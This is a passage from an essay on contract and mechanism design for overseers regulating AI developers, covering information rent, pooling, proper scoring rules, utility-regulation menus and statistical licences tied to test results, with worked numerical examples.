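If the overseer can use both penalties and rewards, it may not have to leave the developer any rent. Armstrong and Sappington show that even an imprecise later signal can be enough if the agent does not mind risk and nothing limits the payments. For example, the overseer could charge 57 if the test flags a system declared "below" and pay 3 if it does not. On average, the developer of a safe system gains 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and loses 0.05 × 57 = 2.85, so it ends up with 100. The developer of a dangerous system would average 100 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 57 = 67 by lying, so it prefers to tell the truth and get 70. Each developer gets, on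 average, what it would have got from an overseer that already knew the truth. Laffont and Martimort show that, without limits on payments, such a scheme fails only if the signal is equally likely for both types.

Laffont and Martimort show that an overseer can recover the rent in advance if a developer signs the contract before it knows its type and does not mind risk. Suppose a planned system has a 20% chance of turning out dangerous. The bonus would then be worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the developer on average, so the overseer could charge it 6 to sign. This depends on the developer sticking to the contract if it turns out to be a bad deal.

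### Trading rent against efficiency

Baron and Myerson studied information rent in the regulation of monopolies. In their model, the regulator does not know a company's costs, so it sets the price and a subsidy based on the costs the company reports. Armstrong and Sappington give a version with two possible costs. Suppose a unit of electricity costs a company either $4 or $6 to produce, with equal probability, and customers buy 20 − *p* units at a price of $*p*.

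If the regulator always sets the price equal to the reported cost, a company whose cost is $4 a unit can report $6, sell 14 units and make $2 on each. It will report $4 only if the regulator lets it keep at least $28. The regulator can reduce this rent by raising the price to $8 for a company that reports $6, so that customers buy only 12 units. The regulator taxes away the extra $2 a unit, so a company whose cost really is $6 makes no profit. A $4 company that falsely reports $6 would still make $2 a unit, but on 12 units instead of 14, so the rent falls to $24.

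The higher price is wasteful if the company really has high costs, because customers give up two units that are worth more to them than the $6 they cost to produce. The loss comes to $2. Since each cost is equally likely, the regulator saves $2 on average and loses $1. The best price for a company that reports high costs is

high cost + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (high cost − low cost),

where φ is the probability that costs are low and α is how much the regulator values a dollar of profit compared with a dollar of benefit to customers. With φ = 0.5 and α = 0, this gives $6 + $2 = $8. The price for a low-cost company stays at $4, since a high-cost company has no wish to imitate it.

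If the regulator values profits as much as customers' gains (α = 1), it has no reason to reduce the rent and leaves both prices at cost. If it is 90% sure that costs are low and again gives profits no weight, the formula gives $24, a price at which nobody would buy, so the regulator does better to offer only the low-cost contract and go without electricity if costs turn out to be high.

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) allowed for hidden effort as well as hidden information. Their regulator can see a company's final costs, but can't tell whether low costs come from effort or from the company being efficient to begin with. Armstrong and Sappington's simplified version again has two types of company. Suppose an efficient company must spend $10 million to cut its unit cost to $4, and an inefficient one must spend $18 million. Cutting it only to $5 would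 take the efficient company $6 million and the inefficient one $10 million.

If the regulator sets the inefficient company a target of $4 and covers its spending, an efficient company posing as inefficient can keep $8 million. With a target of $5, it can keep only $4 million. The regulator therefore sets the inefficient company a looser target than it would if it knew the company's type, and accepts some unnecessary cost to reduce the rent. The efficient company gets the target that is best for society. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between getting companies to reveal information and having them produce efficiently.

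An overseer that pays bonuses to AI developers could make a similar trade. Suppose it required safeguards costing 10 even for systems declared "below". Hiding a dangerous system would then save its developer only 20, so the expected bonus could fall from 30 to 20. But every developer of a safe system would spend 10 on safeguards it did not need.

### When one rule for everyone is better

If the overseer raises the requirement for "below" systems to 30, every developer buys full safeguards and nobody needs a bonus. This is called pooling, and it may be cheaper than separating. Suppose the overseer minds a dollar of bonus as much as a dollar of unnecessary safeguards. If 20% of systems are dangerous, bonuses cost an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 per system, while requiring full safeguards for everyone wastes 0.8 × 30 = 24. If 60% are dangerous, bonuses cost 18 and universal safeguards waste 12. The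 overseer should therefore require full safeguards for everyone if more than half of the systems are dangerous. With workable penalties, it would not need to pay bonuses and would have less reason to pool.

Separating types can also leave those with nothing to hide worse off, such as the low-risk drivers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance model. Suppose each driver has $100,000 and could lose $64,000 in a crash. High-risk drivers have a 20% chance of crashing and low-risk drivers have a 10% chance. Let each driver's satisfaction be the square root of their wealth, to represent their dislike of risk.

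If premiums just cover claims, full cover costs a high-risk driver $12,800. If low-risk drivers could buy full cover for $6,400, high-risk drivers would buy that policy too. To prevent this, the insurer has to limit the low-risk policy to about $14,000 of cover, which costs $1,400. Low-risk drivers bear the remaining $50,000 of any loss.

If only 10% of drivers are high-risk, everyone would be better off with a single policy that offers full cover at the average price of $7,040. Competing insurers could not sustain that policy, but an overseer without rivals could. It should therefore consider pooling, which means offering everyone the same contract, when the types it worries about are rare and separating them places a heavy burden on everyone else.

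Pooling is also the better choice when a menu would sort agents in the wrong direction. Suppose there is no later test, and the overseer wants developers of dangerous systems to wait a month before release. A dangerous system is more capable and sells better, so early release is worth 20 to its developer but only 10 to the developer of a safe system. If the overseer charges a fee of 15 for early release, the developer of the dangerous system pays it and the developer of the safe one waits. To reverse this, the fee would have to be at least 20 to deter the first developer and at most 10 for the second to accept it. No fee meets both conditions, so the overseer's best option is to give everyone the same release date.

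Laffont and Martimort call this *non-responsiveness*. In their version, a buyer wants more units from high-cost suppliers because their goods are better, but an incentive-compatible menu cannot have high-cost suppliers produce more than low-cost ones. If the conflict is strong enough, the buyer has to offer every supplier the same contract and cannot use what the suppliers know.

Many regulators cannot pay or tax companies. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem under that restriction. They find conditions under which the regulator's best policy is a single price cap that does not depend on what the company reports.

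### What the theory assumes

The overseer in these models knows which types exist and how each would respond to the terms. In the two-track example, it knows what safeguards cost and how often the test makes mistakes. If safeguards actually cost 45, a penalty of 50 would be too low, because the lower limit would be 75. To choose between paying bonuses and requiring safeguards for everyone, the overseer must also know roughly how common dangerous systems are. Real systems come in more than two types, and Laffont and Martimort warn that models with audits lose the single-crossing condition and soon become intractable as the number of types grows.

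The overseer also has to run the tests it promised. If the two-track menu works, every system declared "below" is safe, so the overseer may be tempted to save money by skipping them. Developers that expected this would have no reason to be honest.

Finally, the agent has to work out which contract is best for it and choose it. Singh and colleagues state this assumption, and note that their licences do not physically stop anyone from deploying a system. Real companies may misjudge the odds, as many of the students in Bonn seem to have done near the dividing line. The overseer can allow for this by choosing a penalty well inside the workable range. With a penalty of about 173, the developer of a dangerous system would hide it only if it thought the chance of a flag was below 17%, when the true figure is 60%. The developer of a safe system would pay for unnecessary safeguards only if it thought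 the chance was above 17%, when the true figure is 5%. Either developer would have to misjudge the chance by a factor of about three and a half to choose the wrong contract.

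## Paying for accurate forecasts

With the two-track menu, an overseer learns only which side of a line a developer thinks its system is on. If the penalty is 100, a developer that puts the chance of a flag at 5% and one that puts it at 25% both declare "below", though the overseer may want to examine the second system much more closely. The overseer could instead ask for a number, such as how many of 100 hacking tasks outside testers will get the system to complete, or the chance that they will get it past a danger threshold. One way to get an honest number comes from Soviet central planning.

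### A bonus for ambitious targets

Soviet factories earned bonuses for beating their production targets, which gave them the motive Arrow described for hiding their capacity. In 1971, the government began introducing a scheme that also paid factories for accepting a higher target. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what a factory should do under this scheme.

The planners first set a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory can then choose its own target, and the bonus rises by *b* for each unit the factory adds to the target and falls by *b* for each unit it removes. After production, the factory earns *a* for each unit above its chosen target or loses *c* for each unit below it. The rates must satisfy *a* < *b* < *c*.

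Suppose the tentative target is 100 units, the bonus for meeting it is 1,000 rubles, and the rates are *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3. The factory might produce 90, 110 or 130 units.

| Chosen target | Bonus if output is 90 | Bonus if output is 110 | Bonus if output is 130 | Average if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 960 | 1,020 | 1,040 | 1,007 |
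| 130 | 940 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,000 |

A factory that knows its output in advance does best to name that output as its target. One that thinks all three levels are equally likely should name 110. Each row is a contract, so the factory is choosing from a menu of contracts when it names a target.

The general rule follows from asking what one more unit on the target is worth. It adds *b* to the bonus for certain. If output ends up above the target, one unit fewer counts as extra, which costs the factory *a*. If output falls short, the shortfall is one unit larger, which costs *c*. Let *F* be the probability of falling short. The factory gains on average by raising the target as long as

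*b* − *a*(1 − *F*) − *cF* > 0,

so it should stop where

*F* = (*b* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

If *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 2 and 3, *F* is 1/2, so the best target is the median: output is equally likely to be above or below it. Soviet rules required *a* to be at least 30% below *b*, and *c* to be at least 30% above *b*.

An overseer can change the rates to ask for a different point in the developer's range of expectations. For a dangerous capability, the overseer may care more about a plausible bad case than about the middle of that range. Rates of 0, 9 and 10 make *F* equal to 0.9, so a developer should name a score that it thinks outside testers have a 10% chance of beating.

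The Soviet scheme pays more when output is higher, so copying it directly would reward developers for dangerous systems. The overseer can remove this reward by adding a payment that offsets it. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) gives a general formula for such schemes that allows any added payment that depends only on the result. The developer can't change that payment by changing its forecast, so its best forecast stays the same. If the overseer subtracts 9 for each point the testers score, the rates 0, 9 and 10 become −9, 0 and 1. The developer then loses 9 for each point by which the testers beat its forecast and 1 for each point by which they fall short, and gains nothing from having a more capable system.

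Weitzman also considered factories that can influence their output. If a factory can make up a missing unit for less than the penalty *c*, it will do so, and that lower cost replaces *c* in the formula. At a cost of 2.5 a unit, for example, the factory chooses a target with *F* = 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and then makes up any shortfall. The planners would welcome this because other factories were waiting for the goods, but it would be a problem for an AI overseer, since a developer that can influence the test could make its own forecast come true. The overseer therefore needs a result from testers the developer does not control.

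A risk-averse factory will choose a lower target than the formula gives, and Weitzman could say only that its chance of meeting the target is at least as high as a risk-neutral factory's. The scheme reduced the ratchet effect but did not remove it, because the planners meant to fix the terms for only five years at a time. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's article, addresses both problems using a model with a second period, in which planners revise targets based on past results.

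Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but thought it too early to judge. Some factories reportedly had trouble understanding it, and Weitzman knew of no serious analysis by Soviet planners of how to set the rates. He suggested basing *b* on the value of a promised unit, *a* on the value of an unexpected one, and *c* on the cost of a shortfall. He also thought the idea could help governments that reimburse contractors' costs, for instance by getting a company to reveal early how much an experimental nuclear reactor was likely to cost.

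### Salespeople at IBM Brazil

Jacob Gonik introduced a very similar scheme for IBM's salespeople in Brazil and described it in 1978. Companies often set sales quotas according to how promising a territory is, but the salesperson usually knows the territory best and wants a low quota. Under Gonik's scheme, each salesperson submits a forecast, and the company calculates pay using three rates, as in Weitzman's scheme. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) describes how pay rises at one rate with the forecast and at a lower rate with sales beyond it, and falls at a higher rate with any shortfall.

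Gonik reported that the scheme worked well. This is encouraging, but Gonik also designed the scheme, and a firm's sales can rise for many other reasons.

Chen compared Gonik's scheme with a menu of two contracts, each with a salary and a commission. In his model, a salesperson who dislikes risk knows whether the market is good or bad, and the firm must decide how much to produce before it sees any sales. Both schemes reveal the state of the market. Under Gonik's scheme, a cautious salesperson may bias the forecast, but by the same amount in good and bad markets, so a firm that knows how cautious its salespeople are can correct for this.

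The menu of ordinary contracts still earned the firm more in Chen's numerical tests. Under Gonik's scheme, effort depends only on the rate for raising the forecast, so every salesperson has the same incentive to work. The ordinary menu can offer a higher commission to salespeople in good markets than to those in bad ones. This advantage comes from managing effort, so it would matter less to an overseer that wants only the forecast.

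Scheele notes in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that demand forecasts from sales and marketing departments are often systematically too high, partly because of how companies reward the staff who make them. An overseer needs to know whether a developer has an incentive to overstate or understate its AI's capabilities.

### Paying for a probability

Many safety questions are about whether something will happen, so the natural answer is a probability. Suppose an overseer wants to know the chance that outside testers will get a system past a danger threshold within a month. It can pay for a forecast using a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets the payment from the stated probability and the eventual outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating their true belief maximizes a forecaster's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other answer has a lower expected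 payment.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the best-known one in 1950. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives this *quadratic rule* as 1 − (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Multiplying by a weight *K* sets how much money is at stake. For a developer that believes the probability is *p*, the expected payment is

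*K*[1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *K*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²].

The developer controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the payment otherwise. Here are three possible reports from a developer that believes the chance is 30%, with *K* = 1,000.

| Reported chance | Payment if testers pass the threshold | Payment if they do not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
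| 10% | 190 | 990 | 750 |
| 30% | 510 | 910 | 790 |
| 50% | 750 | 750 | 750 |

The overseer could recover part of this money by charging developers 750 to take part, since even a developer that thinks the chance is 50%, the belief with the lowest expected payment, can count on earning that much.

Like the Soviet scheme, this is a menu. By choosing what to report, the developer chooses a contract with two payments, one for each outcome. If a contract pays *u* when the testers succeed and *v* when they fail, it is worth *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* to the developer, which is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The developer picks the contract whose line is highest at its own *p*, so its best available payoff follows the upper edge of all the lines. This edge is convex, meaning that it can only be straight or bend upwards. For the quadratic rule, it is *K*(1 − *p* + *p*²).

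The argument also works in reverse. An overseer can draw any convex curve *G*(*p*) and offer the lines that touch it from below. A developer that reports *q* gets the line that touches the curve at *q*:

- *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*G*′(*q*) if the event happens
- *G*(*q*) − *qG*′(*q*) if it does not

No line rises above the curve, so the developer can do no better than to choose the line that touches it at its true belief. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) traces this result to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

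*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses the same geometry for menus and scoring rules, which economists and statisticians had mostly studied separately. Its framework covers any scheme in which the payoff from a given report is linear in the agent's true type, including the two-track menu. If *p* is the chance of a flag, declaring "above" is worth 70 and declaring "below" is worth 100 − 100*p*. These two lines cross at *p* = 0.3, so the menu is a crude scoring rule for whether the chance of a flag is above 30%. A finer rule adds more lines. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) uses the connection between menus and scoring rules to design menus of statistical tests.

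Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes. The logarithmic rule pays a developer according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A developer that reports a zero chance of an event therefore owes an infinite amount if the event occurs. An overseer can't collect an infinite penalty, so it would have to cap the penalty or use a bounded rule such as the quadratic one.

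These proofs also assume that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the quadratic rule stops being proper for forecasters who dislike risk. In the table, a report of 50% pays 750 whatever happens, so a cautious developer whose honest estimate is 30% would report something closer to 50% and accept a slightly lower average payment. If the overseer knew exactly how much the developer disliked risk, it could adjust the payments to restore the incentive to report honestly. Without knowing this, it could instead pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, because any forecaster who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning, however cautious they are.

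*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that forecasters must also have a single probability in mind. A developer that can only say "somewhere between 5% and 40%" has no true *p* to report.

### When the answer has consequences

A weather forecaster usually gains nothing from predicting rain, but an AI developer that reports a high chance of danger may have to delay a release or pay for safeguards. The developer therefore has an incentive to report a low chance, as well as an incentive to score well for accuracy.

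Suppose safeguards become steadily stricter as the reported probability rises, and going from a report of 0 to a report of 1 costs the developer *S*. Leaving out terms it can't change, the developer wants to maximise

−*K*(*q* − *p*)² − *Sq*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = *p* − *S* / (2*K*). With *S* = 100 and *K* = 1,000, a developer reports 5 percentage points less than it believes, or zero if it believes less than 5%. For example, a developer that believes 30% reports 25%. The rule fails to prevent this because it penalizes small lies very little. Under-reporting by 0.05 reduces the expected score by 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 and saves 5 in safeguards.

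The bias is worse when all the safeguards start at a cutoff, as they often do under rules built on danger thresholds. Suppose the developer pays *S* if it reports at least *t* and nothing otherwise. If its true belief *p* is above *t*, it can report just under *t* and lose about *K*(*p* − *t*)² in score. It comes out ahead if *p* is within √(*S* / *K*) of the cutoff. With the same numbers, that distance is 0.32, so if the cutoff is 20%, every developer with a belief between 20% and about 52% would report just under 20%.

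| Weight *K* (with *S* = 100) | Bias if the cost rises steadily | Distance above a cutoff within which developers misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

To keep misreporting within 0.05 of a cutoff, the overseer needs a scoring weight 400 times the developer's stake. If safeguards cost $100 million, the difference between the best and worst possible scores would have to be $40 billion. It is much cheaper to make requirements stricter gradually than to impose them all at a single cutoff.

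*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies how to pay a forecaster who has a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. Boutilier proved that honesty is optimal only if the payment equals a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. A developer loses from strict safeguards, so the overseer would add that loss back. With the steadily rising cost, the overseer would pay an extra *S* × *q*, which would remove the bias.

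To compensate a developer for its stake in the decision, the overseer has to know the stake. Boutilier showed that if the overseer has only an estimate, a forecaster may still misreport, but by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the error in the estimate. With *K* = 1,000 and a cost of 100, the distance in the table is 0.32 if the overseer ignores the cost, and 0.10 if it compensates the developer at the cutoff but is wrong about the cost by 10. Small misreports near a cutoff also do limited harm if the overseer has put the cutoff where it is nearly indifferent between the two decisions. The overseer could also keep the cutoff secret, which makes it harder for a developer to tell which lie would change the decision, although a developer with a fair guess about the cutoff would still be tempted to lie.

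Developers will often know their stake much better than the overseer does. Cowgill (2026) proves a stronger negative result for this case in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*. The example is a manager who forecasts demand for a product and may personally gain from expanding the factory. If managers with the same forecast can have different stakes, and the forecast is used to decide on the expansion, no payment scheme in which they report only the forecast can get all of them to report it exactly.

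Two managers with the same forecast face the same payments, so their payoffs differ only by the difference in their stakes multiplied by the probability of expansion. For both to be honest at every forecast, this difference must stay the same as the forecast changes, so the probability of expansion must too. The firm can therefore get a fully truthful forecast only if it ignores the forecast when deciding whether to expand.

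Cowgill's solution lets the choice depend on the stake as well. In one version, the manager can have the expansion but must pay the firm 1 if demand turns out low. A manager whose private gain is 0.5 accepts if the chance of high demand is at least 50%, and one whose gain is 0.1 accepts only if it is at least 90%. With the distributions of stakes and forecasts that Cowgill assumes, the firm earns as much from this offer as it could if it saw the forecast directly. In other cases, the firm has to pay managers extra or turn down some profitable expansions.

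The two-track menu also uses an offer of this kind. If the overseer does not know how much a developer would save on safeguards, the developer's choice can still lead to a sensible decision about the safeguards, but the overseer cannot infer the probability from it.

Cowgill's model also requires that everyone can see how demand turned out, whether or not the firm expanded. The AI equivalent is a question that the overseer can settle for every system, such as whether outside testers can get it past a capability threshold. Nobody can observe whether a system with safeguards would have caused an accident without them, so an overseer can't directly score a forecast of that.

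### Menus in utility regulation

Regulators of energy and telephone companies have used some of these ideas on large firms, so their experience is more relevant to AI than experience with students or salespeople.

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, included a menu of contracts in its 2005–2010 price control for local electricity networks and later called the mechanism the *information quality incentive*. Each company forecast its investment spending, and Ofgem made its own estimate. A company whose forecast was close to Ofgem's estimate received extra income and kept a larger share of any savings. A company with a higher forecast got a larger allowance but kept a smaller share of any savings. In the table below, Ofgem's estimate is 100.

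| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed spending | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Company's share of savings or overspending | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Extra income | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Result if it spends 100 | **4.5** | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −3.5 | **−2.4** | −3.4 |
| Result if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | **−7.4** |

A company that expects to spend 120 does best by forecasting 120, though it still loses 2.4. As with the Soviet factories, the best result in each row comes from an accurate forecast.

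The incentive fails if the company's forecast can affect Ofgem's estimate. Suppose the company forecasts 132 instead, and this persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate from 100 to 110. The forecast is still 20% above the estimate, so the company keeps 30% of any saving, but its allowance is now 121. If it spends 120, it gains about 1 overall instead of losing 2.4. A regulator that relies on companies for much of its data will find it hard to keep its estimate independent, and an AI overseer might have the same trouble if its information about a system came mainly from the developer. Ofgem dropped the mechanism from its next generation of price controls, the first of which began in 2021.

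In 1991, the US Federal Communications Commission began giving large local telephone companies a simpler choice. It capped their prices for connecting long-distance calls, and the cap changed each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, which companies could choose to be 3.3% or 4.3%. Those that chose 4.3% could earn a higher rate of return before they had to share profits with customers, so that option should have appealed to companies that expected to cut their costs quickly. In 1995, the commission offered 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.3%, with no profit-sharing for companies that chose 5.3%. In 1997, it replaced the menu with a single figure of 6.5%.

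Neither case is a clean test of whether menus produce honest reports, because the regulators did not assign some companies to a menu and others to a single rule, and they also changed other parts of their price controls. Both cases do show that a regulator can write such a menu into real rules and get large companies to choose from it.

*Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment* (Tangerås and Gick, 2023) observes that agreements between regulators and companies are usually one-size-fits-all, even though the standard theory calls for a separate contract for each type of company.

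A long menu may add little. William Rogerson showed in 2003 that a choice between just two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement of costs, can achieve at least three-quarters of the gain from the best possible menu. His proof assumes that every cost level within a range is equally likely and that effort becomes more burdensome in a particular way. The result is encouraging for an overseer that wants something like the two-track menu, though Rogerson measured the regulator's savings, not how much the regulator learned.

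Choosing well from a menu can also be difficult. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a quadratic scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, so in theory a dislike of risk should not affect reports. The researchers could identify false reports because they had told participants the true odds of some events. Participants who received full information about the payments gave more false reports than those who did not. More than 40% of the informed participants' reports were false, and these tended to be closer to 50% than the true odds were. When the researchers had people choose among the available pairs of payments, without asking for a probability, most did not pick the pair that is best in theory.

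The shape of the quadratic rule may explain part of this. In the earlier example, moving from a report of 30% to one of 50% raises the payment for the unlikely outcome by 240 and lowers the payment for the likely one by 160. That looks like a good trade to anyone who ignores how likely each outcome is. An AI company can hire someone to do the calculation, so it might make fewer such mistakes than experimental participants. But an overseer could hardly hide the payment terms from a company with millions of dollars at risk, even if hiding them worked better in the laboratory.

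Regulators may also have more ordinary reasons. Many either cannot pay companies or know too little about the companies' costs, and a single rule is easier to defend when a company complains that a competitor got better terms.

Some regulators instead set one rule and let companies ask for an exception. Under Sweden's Electricity Act, for example, a network company can ask for a higher limit on its revenue if circumstances justify a substantial increase. Tangerås and Gick show that such an escape clause can improve on a single contract when a regulator can't offer a full menu, because asking for the exception reveals something about a company's costs. In their model, companies still don't fully reveal their costs. The regulator writes the new terms after hearing the report, so a high-cost company sometimes understates its costs to avoid being left with no profit.

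## Contracts whose payoff depends on a test

In the two-track menu, the overseer sets a penalty to match the error rates of its test. Many regulators simply announce a pass mark and approve any product that clears it. Statisticians usually choose the mark by convention, often so that a worthless product passes 5% of the time, but whether that rate is safe depends on who applies.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats the applicants as gamblers. Suppose a trial costs 10 (in millions of dollars) and approval is worth 1,000. A company that knows its drug is worthless can expect to make 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 by running the trial anyway. If approval were worth only 100, the company would expect to lose 5 and would not bother. To keep such applicants out, the regulator needs

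false-pass rate < cost of the trial / value of approval,

which is 1% in the example.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same numbers to show how much damage the wrong pass mark can do. If the test passes 80% of effective drugs and companies submit 20 worthless drugs for each effective one, 56% of approved drugs are worthless.

Tetenov thinks a regulator should take such ratios seriously, because good ideas are scarce and anyone can easily produce bad ones. The regulator can't check how many bad ideas it is deterring, since the people who have them never apply. A false-pass rate below the cost-to-value ratio protects the regulator however many bad ideas there are, because anyone with a worthless product would then expect to lose money by applying.

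The right significance threshold therefore differs from one market to another. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts it at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) uses a different model and finds that 5% fits the median revenues in three major drug categories.

For frontier AI, the cost of taking the test could be tiny relative to the value of passing, because a developer that has already built a system pays only for the evaluation. If that costs $1 million and a release without safeguards is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below 0.1%, which few AI tests could guarantee. The overseer could also raise the cost of trying. Adding a non-refundable fee of $50 million would make a test with a 5% false-pass rate just strict enough.

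### Licences that grow with the evidence

Tetenov's regulator can only approve or reject, and it has to know what approval is worth. Bates and colleagues relax both restrictions with what they call a *statistical contract*:

1. The applicant picks a licence *f* from a menu.
2. It pays *C* to run a trial.
3. The trial produces data *Z*, whose distribution depends on the product's true quality.
4. The applicant may earn at most *f*(*Z*) from the product.

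An applicant with a worthless product can't gain on average if the average of *f*(*Z*) is at most *C*, or equivalently, if the average of *f*(*Z*) / *C* is at most 1. Statisticians call such a quantity an *e-value*, which is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if the *null hypothesis* is true. The null hypothesis is the claim that the test tries to reject, in this case that the product is worthless. So applicants with worthless products can't gain on average exactly when *f*(*Z*) / *C* is an e-value for every licence on the menu.

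An e-value is like the return on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a return of $25 is evidence against the hypothesis. The more familiar *p-value* is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains that an e-value of 25 justifies rejecting the hypothesis at the 5% level even if the researcher chose that level after seeing the data, while a p-value of 0.04 does so only if the researcher chose the level beforehand.

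In the AI case, the null hypothesis is that the system is dangerous. Suppose outside testers set it five attack tasks. A dangerous system completes each task with probability 0.5 and a safe one with probability 0.1. Taking part costs $10 million. An overseer could offer these three licences, with permitted profit in millions of dollars.

| Licence | No task completed | One | Two | Three or more | Average for a dangerous system | Average for a safe system |
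|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 320 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 189 |
| Lenient | 53 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| Graded | 189 | 21 | 2 | under 1 | 10 | 119 |

The graded licence starts at 10. A safe system fails each task with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, so each failed task multiplies the licence by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each completed task multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

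The developer of a dangerous system only breaks even with any of the three licences, and would lose money if the fee were slightly higher. The developer of a safe system should take the strict licence if it can earn 320. If its market is worth only 53, the strict licence gives it 0.59 × 53 = 31 on average and the lenient one 49. Bates and colleagues prove that a developer choosing among all valid licences will always want an all-or-nothing one, with a false-pass rate of *C* divided by the most it could earn. This is Tetenov's ratio, but here the applicant calculates it, so the overseer doesn't need to know the value of the release. The overseer does need the power to cap profits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, does not cap them.

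The menu can be very large without being hard to run, because the applicant proposes any licence it likes and the overseer checks that a worthless applicant would get at most *C* from it on average. Bates and colleagues also show that menus of this kind are the only ones that give a regulator the best worst-case result when it has no idea how many applicants are worthless. Worthless applicants who dislike risk still stay out, though some good applicants may stay out too.

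They then ask whether a company would profit from putting a known placebo through the FDA's approval process. They assume that trials cost $50 million in total and simplify the agency's practice to three rules.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
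| One trial with a stricter mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, either one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The loosest rule is rare, but the FDA approved the drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. The table shows calculated incentives and contains no evidence that any company has tried this.

### Choosing a test as well as a price

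Bates and colleagues assume that applicants know whether their product works. Shi and colleagues study applicants who have only an estimate of the probability that it does. Each contract in their menu sets a pass mark, a reward for passing and a fee for taking part. The regulator would like to give an easy test to applicants who are probably good and a hard one to those who are probably bad, but it can't tell them apart.

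Suppose an overseer offers developers two tests, each with a reward of 100 for passing. The strict test passes 1% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, and the lenient test passes 10% and 80%. The strict test costs 10 to take and the lenient one 38. One developer thinks its system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and another thinks the chance for its own system is 60%.

| Developer's own estimate of danger | Chance of passing: strict / lenient | Expected gain: strict / lenient |
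|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.2% / 66% | 22.2 / **28** |
| 60% | 16.6% / 38% | **6.6** / 0 |

Moving to the lenient test raises the confident developer's chance of passing by 33.8 points and the doubtful developer's by 21.4. The extra fee is 28, so only the confident developer gains by paying it. Each developer therefore chooses the test the overseer intended for it, and the overseer learns from the choice whether the developer puts the danger above or below about 39%.

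With more contracts, the overseer can get a finer estimate, as it can with a scoring rule. Shi and colleagues prove that a menu separates every type if and only if the developers' best available gain, plotted against their estimate of the danger, is a decreasing, strictly convex curve that never drops below zero.

The most surprising result is that the menu can cost almost no more than a single contract that the most doubtful acceptable applicant would only just accept. Better applicants must gain something extra from the menu, but the overseer can make that extra as small as it likes, because an easier test is already worth something to them. The overseer saves money by making the curve almost straight, but a developer then loses almost nothing by picking a neighbouring contract. A cheap menu therefore works only on developers that calculate precisely and have no other reason to distort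 their answers.

It also requires control over all three terms, but the market usually decides what a release is worth. If the reward is the same in every contract, Shi and colleagues find only one separating menu, and it can't separate the most confident applicants. In one of their simulations, it separates only applicants who put the chance of a bad product at 64% or more. The cost is also no longer negligible, though the market bears it and the regulator collects the surcharges for easier tests.

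All of this assumes that the regulator knows how often good and bad products pass, and that applicants can't influence the result once they have entered. Shi and colleagues have in mind experiments that researchers register in advance or that outsiders verify. Developers can influence many tests of AI systems, and this problem is serious enough to treat separately.

### Rules that no licence can enforce

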